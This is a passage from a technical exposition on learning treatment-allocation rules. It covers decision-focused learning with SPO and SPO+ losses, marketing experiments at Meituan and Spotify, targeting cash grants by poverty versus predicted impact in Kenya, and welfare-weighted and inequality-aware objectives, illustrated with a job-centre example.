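To find the best rule, their method needs a number of observations per type of person proportional to $\sigma^2/\tau_{\min}^2$, where $\sigma$ measures how much outcomes vary and $\tau_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest effect among the types. If the treatment has no effect on one type, no amount of data is enough, although the decision for that type makes no difference. Identifying one type that gains and one that loses is enough to beat both uniform rules, however small the other effects are.

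Even this can be hard. At the job centre, the course harms only group D, and only by 2 points. A trial with 50 people on the course and 50 off it estimates that effect with a standard error of 8 points, and reducing the error to 1 point would take about 6,600 people from group D. Limited places make the task easier, because the centre can't treat everyone and the natural comparison is a lottery. With 100 places, a lottery among all 400 people gains 8.75 jobs. A ranking does better if it puts either B or C first, which would happen more than nine times in ten with a trial of 50 people on the course and 50 off it in each group.

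Showing that a better rule exists can take even less data, because the analyst can pool evidence from many types. Suppose we have one noisy estimate for each of 10,000 types. If the course helped none of them, we would expect at most about 5,000 positive estimates, give or take 50. Finding 5,300 would show that it helps some types, without showing which. A similar test can look for types it harms. Bastani and colleagues prove that in some cases an analyst can show that a better rule exists long before anyone can find one. However, their proof uses a specially built example and covers only methods that treat the types with the highest standardised estimates first. Where the result applies, a body could learn, before it knows whom to target, that it is worth collecting more data.

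### Why the most accurate model may not allocate best

If errors far from the cut-off do little harm, average accuracy is a poor way to choose between models. The German simulation by Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues shows how much a model's usefulness can depend on the decision. They combined 13 recorded characteristics of real job seekers with simulated outcomes and trained three versions of an X-learner, one on 5,000 people from 2016, one on only 500 people, and one on a sample deliberately made less like the people it would serve. They then applied each version to job seekers from 2018 under three kinds of budget: no limit, a fixed number of places, and a fixed sum of money with costs that varied between people.

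For each budget, they compared the people the model selected with those who would have been selected using the true effects. When the limited budgets covered less than half of the people, decisions without a limit were the most accurate. The change in population did the most damage when there were few places, less when the limit was on money, and the least when there was no limit. Because the model was the same each time, a single figure for the error in its effect estimates could not have revealed these differences.

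However, the comparison counts every wrongly chosen person equally. By Casacuberta and Hardt's argument, choosing the wrong person near the cut-off barely reduces the total gain, so the welfare loss may have been smaller than the results suggest.

One response is to train the model to rank people correctly. Adding 10 points to every estimate makes them much less accurate but leaves the ranking unchanged. *Learning to Rank for Optimal Treatment Allocation Under Resource Constraints* describes trees that split people to maximise the expected benefit of the resulting allocation. On synthetic data, these trees produced a larger total benefit than methods that estimate effects.

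The playlist result that Fernández-Loría and Provost cited comes from *A Comparison of Methods for Treatment Assignment* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and colleagues, 2023), which reports the largest test on real data. Spotify had randomly used one of four systems to build each playlist, which gave 770 million observations. No single system was clearly better for everyone than the one already in use. The researchers trained decision trees for three purposes and used each to choose a system for each listener based on five characteristics, such as country and subscription type. They tested the trees on listeners held back from training.

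| What the trees learned to predict | Error in estimated effects | Increase in songs played |
|---|---|---|
| Number of songs played | 46.287 | 2.88% |
| Effect of each system | 46.276 | 2.78% |
| Best system for the listener | 46.305 | 3.71% |

The trees with the most accurate effect estimates gave the smallest increase, and those with the least accurate estimates gave the largest. The errors differ by less than 0.1%, since most of the error is noise that no model can predict.

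This can happen because the simple model that fits the effects best may not separate the people who should be treated from those who should not, which is also why linear regression and linear EWM can disagree. In a small simulation by Fernández-Loría and colleagues, a tree with one split, trained to estimate effects with unlimited data, treated everyone, although some people did not benefit. When the tree was trained to make the treatment decision instead, it made every decision correctly, although its error in estimating effects was almost three times as large.

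The playlist test had no budget limit, because every listener could have any system. If the company could afford a new system for only some listeners, a model that predicts only the best system for each listener could not rank them by how much they would gain. Fernández-Loría and colleagues accept that predicted outcomes or effects can be more useful under such constraints. A public body with limited places can still train its estimates to improve the resulting allocation, as smart predict-then-optimise does.

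## Smart predict-then-optimise

A plug-in rule is made by fitting a model of the effects and then using it to choose the allocation. In **decision-focused learning**, the model is instead judged by its allocations while it is being fitted. Elmachtoub and Grigas developed the best-known way of doing this in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (2017; published in *Management Science* in 2022).

### Scoring a prediction by its decision

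Elmachtoub and Grigas start from a planning problem, such as choosing a route for a delivery van. The planner knows the set $S$ of allowed decisions $w$, but not the cost vector $c$, which holds the travel time on each road. The total cost is the sum $c^\top w$. The planner does know some characteristics, such as the weather and the time of day, and uses them to predict the costs as $\hat c$. Software then finds $w^*(\hat c)$, the cheapest allowed decision if the predictions were right. The **SPO loss** is the extra cost of that decision:

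$$\ell_{\text{SPO}}(\hat c, c) = c^\top w^*(\hat c) - \min_{w \in S} c^\top w .$$

Treatment effects are gains, so they enter the SPO loss as negative costs. If $\tau$ holds the true effects and $\hat\tau$ the predicted ones, the loss is the total true effect of the best allocation minus that of the allocation chosen using $\hat\tau$.

Suppose the job centre has one place, and the course would raise the chance of a job by 20 points for an applicant from group B and by 12 points for one from group C. A model that predicts gains of 40 and 12 points has a total squared error of 400, but choosing the applicant with the higher prediction still gives the place to the one from group B, who benefits more. If a model predicts 15 and 16, its total squared error is only 41, but the place goes to the applicant from group C and the gain is 8 points smaller than it could have been.

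Doubling every prediction leaves the decision, and therefore the SPO loss, unchanged. A model trained only on this loss may predict a gain of 40 points when the true gain is 20, so a caseworker should not read its output as the size of an effect. A model that predicts zero for everyone makes all allocations look equally good, and it would have zero loss if the planner happened to pick the best one. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore calculate the loss from the worst of the tied decisions.

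They illustrate the difference with 20 past observations of two roads between two points, where each road's cost is a nonlinear function of a single characteristic. Straight lines fitted by least squares stay close to the data, but they cross far from the point where the cheaper road changes, so the planner takes the wrong road for every value in between. Lines fitted with the SPO loss fit the data poorly but choose the right road for all 20 observations.

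### A loss that a model can be trained on

Most models learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the predictions in the direction that lowers the loss. The SPO loss gives no such direction. If the prediction for C stays at 16 and the one for B rises from 15, the loss stays at 8 until B's prediction passes 16 and then drops to 0, so its slope is zero on both sides of the jump.

Elmachtoub and Grigas replace it with a convex loss, called **SPO+**, that is never smaller than the SPO loss. Write $G(\tau) = \max_{w \in S} \tau^\top w$ for the best achievable total effect. All decisions that look best under the predictions have the same predicted total, $G(\hat\tau)$. For any number $\alpha$, the SPO loss is therefore

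$$\max_{w \text{ best under } \hat\tau} (\alpha\hat\tau - \tau)^\top w \;-\; \alpha\, G(\hat\tau) + G(\tau).$$

Three steps lead from here to SPO+.

1. Let $w$ range over all allowed decisions instead of only those that look best. The maximum can only rise. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that this step costs nothing if $\alpha$ is chosen well for each case.
2. Set $\alpha = 2$ for every case. A common value of $\alpha$ mostly just fixes the scale of the predictions.
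3. Replace $G(\hat\tau)$ with $\hat\tau^\top w^*(\tau)$, the predicted total effect of the truly best decision. This is at most $G(\hat\tau)$, so the loss rises again.

The result is

$$\ell_{\text{SPO+}}(\hat\tau, \tau) = \max_{w \in S}\,(2\hat\tau - \tau)^\top w \;-\; (2\hat\tau - \tau)^\top w^*(\tau).$$

Since $2\hat\tau - \tau = \tau + 2(\hat\tau - \tau)$, the formula doubles the error in every prediction, then measures how far the truly best decision falls short of the one that scores highest on the resulting values. With one place, the loss is 8 minus twice the predicted lead of B over C, or zero if that difference is negative.

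| Predictions for B and C (truth 20 and 12) | Squared error | SPO loss | SPO+ loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 12 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| 17 and 14 | 13 | 0 | 2 |
| 15 and 16 | 41 | 8 | 10 |
| 10 and 22 | 200 | 8 | 32 |

SPO+ still penalises the second row, although the decision is right, because B's predicted lead is less than half of the true lead. But it has a slope that training can use, $2\,(w^*(2\hat\tau - \tau) - w^*(\tau))$. In the third row, this slope pushes the prediction for B up and the one for C down by the same amount. Each training step requires solving the allocation problem once per case. For linear models and simple constraints, standard optimisation software can instead solve the whole training problem.

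A replacement loss is **consistent** if, with unlimited data and a model that can take any form, minimising it also minimises the original loss. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that SPO+ is consistent when, among cases with the same characteristics, the costs vary continuously over all values and symmetrically around their average, and the average costs have a single best decision. Bell-shaped noise satisfies the first two conditions. They also give examples in which one of these two conditions fails and SPO+ leads to the wrong decision. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (Liu and Grigas, 2021) bounds how far the SPO loss can be above its minimum when the SPO+ loss is close to its own minimum.

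Under these conditions, SPO+ and squared error are both smallest when the predictions equal the average costs. The theorem therefore shows that SPO+ is safe but gives no reason to prefer it to ordinary regression.

### The same thing as empirical welfare maximisation

Elmachtoub and Grigas assume that the records contain the true costs, so the planner knows the travel time on every road in every past case, including the roads the van did not take. The job centre has no such records, because it never observes the effect of the course on anyone.

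An obvious substitute is the doubly robust score $\Gamma_i$, which averages to the treatment effect. Take a yes-or-no treatment with no budget, and let $\pi_f$ be the rule that treats people when the model's prediction $f(x)$ is positive. Judged by the score, the best decision for person $i$ is to treat if $\Gamma_i$ is positive, so the person's SPO loss is $\max\{\Gamma_i, 0\} - \pi_f(X_i)\,\Gamma_i$. Averaging over the sample gives

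$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell_i = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max\{\Gamma_i, 0\}}_{\text{the same for every model}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \pi_f(X_i)\,\Gamma_i}_{\text{estimated gain of the rule}} .$$

The model affects only the last term, which empirical welfare maximisation (EWM) maximises. Minimising the SPO loss is therefore EWM over the rules the model can express. A linear model gives linear eligibility scores, and a tree model gives a decision-tree rule.

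In the trial with eight people, the positive scores add up to 6, so the constant is 0.75. Treating only the first group has an estimated gain of 0.25 and an average SPO loss of 0.5. Treating nobody or everybody has a loss of 0.75, and treating only the second group has a loss of 1. Only differences in loss between models are meaningful, because no rule could bring the loss to zero. That would require treating exactly the people whose scores turn out positive, and the scores depend on outcomes that occur after the centre decides.

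The equivalence holds for the SPO loss but not for SPO+, which can lead to the wrong decision with scores like these. In the yes-or-no case, the SPO+ penalty for a wrong prediction grows at the same rate whether the person's score is 0.1 or 4, so with unlimited data the prediction for a group is positive only if more than half of its members have positive scores. In the job centre's files for group A, 70% of the doubly robust scores are negative, most of them only slightly, because most people took the course and did not find work. The average score is still +5 points, but SPO+ would predict a loss of about 7 points, and the group would be refused the course. The consistency theorem doesn't apply because scores for yes-or-no outcomes are neither continuous nor symmetric. Weighting each person's penalty by the size of their score, as outcome-weighted learning does, solves this problem.

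*Contextual Linear Optimization with Bandit Feedback* (Hu, Kallus and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to decisions with several parts, where the records show only the total result. Its example is a trip whose total duration is known but not the time on each road. For a job centre, the parts could be a course, childcare and a travel card, with one recorded outcome per person. If the effects of the parts add up, people who got one combination provide evidence about others, and Hu and colleagues build a doubly robust score that uses this evidence. When each person gets exactly one option, the score reduces to the usual one. They also recommend a flexible model to compute the scores and a simpler one to define the rule.

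### What a shared budget changes

The SPO loss can handle a limit on places, because the limit is another constraint on $w$. The loss is still a constant minus the estimated gain, but the limit ties everyone's decisions together. Whether someone from group C gets a place now depends on the predictions for all the applicants, not only on that person's own characteristics, so each batch has a single loss. A centre that shares out 100 places among 400 people every month therefore gains one training example a month and has 36 after three years.

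Training also becomes slow, since every step requires solving the allocation problem again. *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) speeds up training for assignment and budget problems by solving them only occasionally and using the resulting dual prices in between.

A price can also separate people again. If each person costs $C_i$ to treat and a unit of budget has price $\lambda$, the rule treats everyone whose predicted gain exceeds $\lambda C_i$. The loss for one person is then

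$$\max\{\Gamma_i - \lambda C_i,\, 0\} - \pi_f(X_i)\,(\Gamma_i - \lambda C_i),$$

and every person is a training example once more. A larger budget means a lower price. However, a fixed price requires the model to get the size of the gains right, which a fixed number of places does not. For the job centre's 100 places, any price between 12 and 20 points gives the correct allocation. Suppose the analyst picks 15, and the model predicts 14 for group B and 13 for group C. At that price nobody gets a place and the loss is 5 points for each member of B. With 100 places to fill, the same predictions would give a perfect allocation. The analyst can avoid this by recalculating the price from the predictions so that it always uses up the budget.

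Sometimes the constrained problem is solved after treatment. Guo, Jordan and Zhou (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation with Policy-Dependent Optimization Response*, consider a firm that pays bonuses to some workers and then matches workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. The value of the bonuses depends on the match, so an average of individual outcomes does not measure it. They suggest that job training could be similar, because trained people compete for a limited number of vacancies, as the French experiment found.

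Even predictions that are right on average mislead a planner who picks the option with the lowest predicted cost. Suppose two workers would each charge 10 for a job, and the estimate for each is equally likely to be 8 or 12, independently of the other. The lower estimate averages 9, so the planner expects to pay 9 on average but pays 10. Guo and colleagues call this optimisation bias and develop a correction for it.

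### Causal versions and their tests in marketing

The most extensive tests of decision-focused learning with treatment effects come from Meituan, a Chinese food delivery platform. In *Decision Focused Causal Learning for Direct Counterfactual Marketing Optimization*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024) choose a daily discount of 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20% for each shop, within a budget. Their model predicts the orders $\hat r_{ij}$ and the cost $\hat c_{ij}$ for shop $i$ under discount $j$, and picks the discount with the largest $\hat r_{ij} - \lambda \hat c_{ij}$.

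They train on data from a randomised trial. If $N_t$ of the $N$ observations got discount $t$, the decision loss is

$$-\sum_\lambda \sum_i \frac{N}{N_{t_i}}\,(r_i - \lambda c_i)\,p_i(\lambda),$$

where $r_i$ and $c_i$ are the recorded orders and cost, and $p_i(\lambda)$ is the probability that the model would choose the discount the shop actually had. $N/N_{t_i}$ is one over the assignment probability, so this is EWM with plain weighting, a price on spending, and a smoothed choice in place of the jump. Adding up the loss over several prices prepares the model for several budgets. The full loss also includes ordinary prediction error, which keeps the predictions roughly on the scale of real orders.

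The smoothing uses the softmax function, which gives each option a probability that rises with its predicted net gain. These probabilities depend on the units. An option that is 8 points better than doing nothing gets a probability of 99.97% if the gain is recorded as 8, and 52% if it is recorded as 0.08. So one version of the method includes a setting that controls how strongly the probabilities favour the option with the highest predicted gain. The version that did best finds the smallest change in each prediction that would switch a shop's discount, and uses the resulting change in the loss as a slope.

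Zhou, Huang and colleagues trained their models on the first week of a two-week trial with 2.8 million observations and tested them on the second. Averaged over six budgets, the best version produced 2.85% more orders than a model trained only to predict, although its predictions were slightly less accurate. At each budget, it produced roughly as many orders as the prediction-only model did at the next budget up. The researchers then ran a four-week live test on 310,000 shops.

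Training only on trial data has a drawback, because randomised discounts are expensive and the data are therefore limited. Meituan has far more ordinary records, but these reflect past decisions about who got which discount. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Level Decision-Focused Causal Learning for Large-Scale Marketing Optimization*, use both, at two levels:

- At the lower level, the main model learns to predict outcomes from the ordinary records. For the discounts a shop did not get, it learns from made-up outcomes, called pseudo-labels. Each one is a weighted average of the main model's own prediction and the prediction of a second model trained on the trial.
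- At the upper level, a further model sets these weights. Its training aims to make the main model's decisions, after it has learned from the ordinary records, as good as possible when judged on the trial data.

The biased records therefore provide most of the information, while the trial determines how the model uses them, so the weight on prediction error need not be chosen by hand. The method also recalculates the price for the actual budget instead of using several fixed prices. In an offline test with 5.5 million trial observations and 22.2 million ordinary ones, the basic two-level method increased orders by 2.77% compared with a model trained only to predict. The decision loss alone accounted for 1.67 percentage points of this increase, and most of the rest came from adding the ordinary records.

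The table gives the results of the live tests. The baseline in each test is a model trained only to predict, whose predictions are then used to solve the same kind of budget problem.

| Test | Method | Increase in orders |
|---|---|---|
| 310,000 shops, four weeks | Decision loss, trial data only | 2.17% |
| 790,000 shops, four weeks | Trial data used to correct ordinary records, no decision loss | 0.91% |
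| 790,000 shops, four weeks | Decision loss, trial data only | 1.80% |
| 790,000 shops, four weeks | Two levels, both kinds of data | 3.00% and 3.22% (two versions) |

Calculated from the weekly figures, the increases for the two-level versions are slightly smaller, at 2.97% and 3.11%. The better version's lead over the ordinary model ranged from 1.9% to 4.7% from week to week. These are good experiments because shops were randomly assigned to methods, but shops on the same platform compete for customers, so some of the extra orders may have been taken from shops in the other groups.

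*Optimal Treatment Assignment from Observational Data*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, describes a method that does not need a trial. The method fills in the missing outcomes with pseudo-outcomes and computes the decision loss from them. The paper tests it on synthetic data and on records from the ride-hailing company Didi Chuxing. The method's weakness is that any hidden confounding in the records passes into the pseudo-outcomes and then into the decision loss.

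Frauen, Melnychuk and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment Effect Estimation for Optimal Decision-Making*, study the simpler case without a budget, in which people get the treatment if their estimated effect is positive. They prove that leading methods for estimating effects can be suboptimal for this decision and propose a training objective designed for it.

Most of this evidence comes from commerce, although a later section describes an application to the distribution of medicines in Sierra Leone. A delivery platform can run trials with millions of observations, sees the outcome the same day and loses little from a wrong discount, whereas a job centre may have a few hundred people in a trial and wait a year for the result. The two-level method looks more relevant to the job centre than the one-level method, since many public bodies have a small trial and a large archive. However, the smallest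 trial sample used to train it in the tests had about 700,000 observations, so it is unclear whether the upper level can learn anything useful from 400 observations.

### When fitting first does better

Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, give a simple example in which training on the decision wastes information. The net effect of a treatment rises linearly with some characteristic. The analyst knows the slope but not where the effect crosses zero, and observes a noisy reading of the effect for each person. An analyst who fits first averages over everybody to locate the line. The squared error in the crossing point then shrinks like $1/n$, and so does the regret, which is proportional to it. An analyst who trains on the decision picks the cut-off that would have done best in the sample. A cut-off's performance in the sample changes only when someone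 moves from one side of it to the other, so two cut-offs with nobody between them perform equally well.

In simulations with 32 to 2,048 people, the regret from fitting first fell in proportion to about $n^{-1.02}$ and the regret from training on the decision to about $n^{-0.67}$. With eight times as many people, the first falls by a factor of about 8 and the second by a factor of about 4. More generally, let $\alpha$ measure how rare close decisions are, as in Kitagawa and Tetenov's condition on effects near zero. With a correct model, the two bounds on regret shrink roughly like

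$$n^{-(1+\alpha)/2} \quad \text{(fit first)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad n^{-(1+\alpha)/(2+\alpha)} \quad \text{(train on the decision)}.$$

They are equal only when $\alpha = 0$, which allows any number of close decisions.

Elmachtoub (a co-inventor of the SPO loss), Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, reach a similar conclusion for problems with curved costs, such as deciding how much stock to order. If the model is correct and the sample large, fitting first makes regret above any given level less likely, so average regret is lower too. This is because regret in such problems depends on the squared errors in the model's parameters, and maximum likelihood, the standard way of fitting, makes these errors as small as possible in large samples.

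Both papers find that the order can reverse when the model is wrong. Elmachtoub and Grigas had tested this on routes through a grid with 40 roads, using linear models with five characteristics while the true costs followed polynomials of degree 1 to 8. For degrees 1 and 2, SPO+ and least squares did about equally well, with least squares slightly ahead when the data were noisy. For higher degrees, SPO+ generally did best, except with the largest sample (5,000 cases), where random forests did about as well as the linear SPO+ model. The playlist trees that Fernández-Loría and colleagues trained to choose a system directly fit this pattern, since a small tree is bound to misrepresent how millions of listeners respond.

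Hu, Kallus and Mao repeated the grid test with a correct model, a wrong linear model and a flexible one. SPO+ did better than fitting first with the wrong linear model, though its results were sometimes still poor. Fitting first did better with the other two, and it did almost as well with the flexible model as with the correct one. The researchers point out that the consistency guarantee for SPO+ holds only if the model is correct, and in that case they would expect fitting first to do better anyway. All these comparisons assume that the records show the true costs, so we cannot tell from them which approach is better when the analyst has to replace the costs with noisy scores.

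An analyst with enough data and the freedom to use a flexible model can therefore fit the effects first. Training on the decision is more attractive when the model must be simple, for example because staff have to explain it to applicants. But Hu, Kallus and Mao ask why anyone who knows the model is wrong should train it on decisions instead of searching directly over a class of rules. For a yes-or-no treatment without a budget, there is no good reason to, because the two methods are the same and EWM software already does the search. Their answer for problems with complicated constraints is that a prediction model makes it easy to construct rules that always satisfy those constraints.

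## Writing need, inequality and fairness into the objective

The rules learned so far give equal weight to every job gained, whoever gains it, which the job centre may not want. Its 100 places would produce 20 extra jobs if they went to group B but only 5 if they went to group A, where nine people in ten stay out of work without help. The centre should prefer group A only if it values one job gained there more than four in group B.

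**Welfare weights** like this are easy to add. If $w(x)$ is the value of a gain to a person with characteristics $x$, the objective becomes

$$E[\,w(X)\,\pi(X)\,\tau(X)\,].$$

The analyst multiplies each person's score by their weight before searching for the best rule, or ranks people by $w(x)\tau(x)$ instead of $\tau(x)$, and the regret guarantees then apply to weighted outcomes. Choosing the weights is harder. If need is measured by the risk of staying out of work, which is 90% in group A and 70% in group B, A's weight is only 1.3 times B's and B still gets every place. No positive weight would put group D on the course, because the course harms that group.

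### Cash grants in Kenya

Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, studied how much a public body gives up by serving the poorest first. The charity GiveDirectly, which Niehaus co-founded, made one-off grants of about \$1,000, three quarters of an average household's yearly spending, to households in western Kenya. Only households with thatched roofs qualified, 35–40% of the total. The researchers randomly chose which of 653 villages would get grants, and later surveyed 4,749 qualifying households in villages with and without grants.

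The researchers predicted two things for each household from 16 characteristics that a benefits office could check, such as household size, widowhood and livestock. A random forest predicted consumption per person without a grant, and a causal forest predicted how much the grant would raise the household's total consumption. Both models used cross-fitting. The researchers then compared the half of households with the lowest predicted consumption with the half with the largest predicted gains. Since households chosen for their extreme predictions are usually less extreme than predicted, the researchers measured what had happened in each half.

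Without a grant, people in the poorest half consumed about \$505 a year, in dollars adjusted for local prices, and people in the high-gain half about \$910. The grant raised a household's yearly consumption by \$247 in the poorest half and \$405 in the high-gain half. The working paper of the same title by Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) has the same gaps. The poorest half was 45% poorer than the high-gain half, and the effect was 64% larger in the high-gain half. Only 26% of the poorest half also belonged to the high-gain half.

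Household size mattered most for both predictions. Households averaged three people in the poorest half and six in the high-gain half, although every household received the same sum. Widows headed 36% of households in the poorest half and 12% in the high-gain half. A larger household may be able to spare someone to start a business. The researchers also saw signs that the high-gain households had previously been short of credit.

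To weigh poverty against gains, the researchers imagined a planner who values consumption of $y$ per person at

$$W(y) = \frac{1 - e^{-\alpha y}}{\alpha}.$$

An extra dollar for a person who consumes $y$ has weight $e^{-\alpha y}$, so a larger $\alpha$ means more concern for the poor. At $\alpha = 0$ every dollar counts the same. The planner gives grants to the half of households where they add most to total welfare. The second column shows the weight on a dollar for someone who consumes \$505 compared with someone who consumes \$910.

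| α | Weight on the poorer person's dollar | Share of the poorest half chosen | Share of the high-gain half chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 26% | 100% |
| 0.0005 | 1.2 | 43% | 79% |
| 0.001 | 1.5 | 54% | 68% |
| 0.0075 | 21 | 91% | 35% |
| 0.015 | 435 | 96% | 29% |

A laboratory study in Nairobi estimated people's own $\alpha$ at about 0.001 on average. Someone with $\alpha = 0.0075$ would swap a coin toss for \$0 or \$100 for a sure \$41, which sounds only mildly cautious, but the same $\alpha$ applied to yearly consumption makes \$1 for one person worth as much as \$21 for another. Haushofer and colleagues therefore conclude that targeting on poverty alone makes sense only for an extremely redistributive planner.

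Their conclusion is about using poverty alone. By a rough calculation from the group averages, a planner who can only choose between the poorest half and the high-gain half would prefer the poorest half if a dollar there is worth more than 1.64 times as much as in the high-gain half ($405/247$). Under logarithmic utility, a common benchmark in which a dollar's value is inversely proportional to consumption, it is worth about 1.8 times as much, so a planner with fairly ordinary views could prefer the poorest half.

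The planner can do better than targeting either the poorest half or the half with the largest predicted gains by using predicted consumption and predicted gains together. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the chosen households consumed about \$550 per person without a grant, close to the level in the poorest half, and gained \$439. That is more than the gain in the half with the largest predicted gains, so the forest's ranking must contain considerable noise. Widows headed 32% of the chosen households, nearly the same share as in the poorest half.

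The case against poverty targeting is weaker in the published paper than in the working paper. In the 2022 working paper, Haushofer and colleagues reported that even the planner with $\alpha = 0.015$ would give 64% of the grants to households outside the poorest half, but the published figure is 4%.

The estimated gains are also much less certain than the poverty levels. In a version that predicted poverty using only households without grants, the gap in consumption between the poorest half and the half with the largest predicted gains had a 95% interval from \$338 to \$466. The gap in gains was \$132, with an interval from −\$21 to \$285. The interval for the gap in asset gains also includes zero. On an index of food security, the poorest half gained slightly more than the half with the largest predicted gains, so there was no trade-off. Haushofer and colleagues consider total food consumption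 a better measure because the grant was the same for every household, and the trade-off reappeared when they used it.

### Why simple regression hides the trade-off

Haushofer and colleagues repeated the analysis with ordinary linear regression, which many anti-poverty programmes use to score households. It predicted that the high-gain half would gain \$821. The actual gain was \$351, compared with \$335 in the regression's poorest half. The regression also put 59% of the poorest half in the high-gain half, while the forest put 26% there. An official using the regression would conclude that serving the poorest is almost the same as serving those who gain most.

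Much of this agreement probably comes from shared noise. The regression estimates the gain as predicted consumption with the grant minus predicted consumption without it. If chance makes the prediction without the grant too low for some kind of household, that household looks poorer than it is and seems to gain more than it does. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the households chosen by regression gained \$346 on average, \$93 less than those chosen with the forests, and were also less poor.

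### One programme in one place

The Kenyan results come from a single large grant to households that were already poor enough to live under thatched roofs, in villages without great inequality. The surveys cover less than three years. A subsidised loan or a training course could produce a different trade-off.

Spillovers add to the uncertainty, because an earlier study of the same programme found that each dollar of grants raised local economic activity by about \$2.50. Haushofer and colleagues could not reliably predict who benefited from grants to their neighbours. They estimate that finding out which kinds of recipients generate the largest spillovers could take an experiment 100 times as large as one that measures the grant's main effects. If recipients who gain more also generate larger spillovers, the case for targeting those who gain most is stronger than the table suggests.

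### Asking the public for the weights

Haushofer and colleagues also estimated a planner's $\alpha$ outside the laboratory, using an Indonesian study in which villagers had ranked households for a small cash transfer at public meetings and in private interviews. The weights that best explained the rankings had an $\alpha$ of about 0.0004, with 17% to 29% more weight for households with children and 47% to 60% more for households headed by widows. Applied to the Kenyan households, these weights select half of the poorest half and 69% of the high-gain half.

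The estimate assumes that everyone gains equally from the transfer. If villagers ranked widows highly because they expected widows to use the money well, the widows' weight partly reflects expected impact. Even so, these weights are far from the factor of four that the job centre would need to prefer group A.

### Curving, ranking and cutting off outcomes

A public body can build its concern about inequality into how it values outcomes, instead of setting weights for different kinds of people. Suppose half of the unemployed would earn \$4,000 without a course and \$5,000 with it, and the other half would earn \$20,000 without it and \$22,500 with it. The course has places for half of the unemployed. Which half should get them depends on how the public body measures welfare.

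| Measure of welfare | Places to lower earners | Places to higher earners | Who gets the places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average earnings | 12,500 | 13,250 | Higher earners |
| Average square root of earnings | 106.1 | 106.6 | Higher earners |
| Average logarithm of earnings | 9.21 | 9.16 | Lower earners |
| Earnings weighted by rank (Gini) | 8,750 | 8,625 | Lower earners |
| Average of the worst-off quarter | 5,000 | 4,000 | Lower earners |
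| Average of the worst-off three quarters | 10,000 | 10,167 | Higher earners |

**Transforming the outcome** is the simplest change. The analyst replaces each person's earnings $Y$ with $U(Y)$, where $U$ is a curve that flattens as earnings rise, and then runs the usual method. Ai, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *Data-Automated Policy Learning for Nonlinear Welfare*, point out that this barely changes the problem, because welfare is still an average in which each person's contribution depends only on that person's own treatment. But it can make estimation harder. Haushofer and colleagues found that models trained on transformed consumption performed poorly because the transformed values varied widely, so they predicted consumption first and applied the curve to the predictions.

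**Rank-based welfare** gives each person a weight that depends on their position in the distribution of outcomes. Kitagawa and Tetenov proposed this in 2021 under the name of equality-minded treatment choice. A standard version, which equals average income times one minus the Gini coefficient of inequality, is

$$\int_0^1 2(1-u)\,F_\pi^{-1}(u)\,du,$$

where $F_\pi^{-1}(u)$ is the outcome below which a share $u$ of people fall when the rule $\pi$ applies. In the example, the lower half gets a total weight of 0.75 and the upper half 0.25, so \$1,000 for a lower earner counts as much as \$3,000 for a higher one.

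**α-expected welfare** is the average outcome of the worst-off share $\alpha$ of people, which has nothing to do with the $\alpha$ of the Kenyan planner:

$$W_\alpha(\pi) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha F_\pi^{-1}(u)\,du.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, α-expected welfare is the ordinary average. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, only the worst outcome counts, and *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* links this limit to John Rawls's difference principle, which judges a society by how its least advantaged members fare. In the example, the lower earners get the places for any $\alpha$ below 0.7.

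Ranks and tail averages are harder to maximise, because no one has a fixed score. Treating one person can change who counts as worst off. For the tail average there is a convenient way round this, since

$$W_\alpha(\pi) = \max_{\eta}\left\{\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\Big(\eta - E[\min\{Y(\pi), \eta\}]\Big)\right\}.$$

For a fixed cut-off $\eta$, the best rule has the highest average outcome when outcomes above $\eta$ count as $\eta$. This is an ordinary policy-learning problem, which the analyst can solve for different cut-offs. The inequality objective $W_\alpha(\pi)$ also measures robustness, because it is the lowest average outcome across all populations where no outcome is more than $1/\alpha$ times as common as now.

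*Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* finds, on the American job-training data, that rules designed for the bottom 25% or 30% of earners do reasonably well by a range of other standards, while rules designed for the average or for the bottom 80% can cost the bottom quarter a lot.

The "worst off" here are the people with the worst outcomes after treatment, whatever their circumstances before it. In the paper's simulated example, treatment raises the average outcome for one kind of person by 1 point, but it also raises the standard deviation of their outcomes from 1 to 2.8. It lowers the average of the worst tenth of their outcomes from 18.6 to 16.5. A planner who looks only at the worst tenth would leave these people untreated despite their average gain.

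When the outcome is a simple yes or no, none of these measures gives group A priority. Applying a curve to outcomes changes nothing because there are only two outcomes, and the gap between them is the same for everyone. Ranks and tail averages depend only on how many people have jobs, so they favour group B or, for the worst-off half, produce a tie. To put group A first, the job centre must set weights by characteristics or apply a curve to people's chances of finding work. A logarithm would not be steep enough, because it gives more value to group B's move from 30% to 50% than to group A's move from 10% to 15%.

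Ai and colleagues extend policy learning to a wide family of such goals and use repeated cross-validation to pick how complex the rule should be. Some of these goals need care. For example, the average income of the poorer half divided by the average income of everyone can rise when some people lose and nobody gains. In the example above, a programme that cut the higher earners' pay by \$2,000 and did nothing for the others would raise this ratio from 0.33 to 0.36. The rank-weighted and tail averages do not have this flaw.

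### Removing a characteristic or its influence

A public body may also require that a rule treat men and women, or people of different origins, alike. Leaving the **protected characteristic** out of the rule is easy but may not achieve this. Suppose the job centre sends everyone who used to earn less than \$20,000 on the course, and that this covers 60% of women and 30% of men. The rule does not mention sex, but women are twice as likely as men to get a place.

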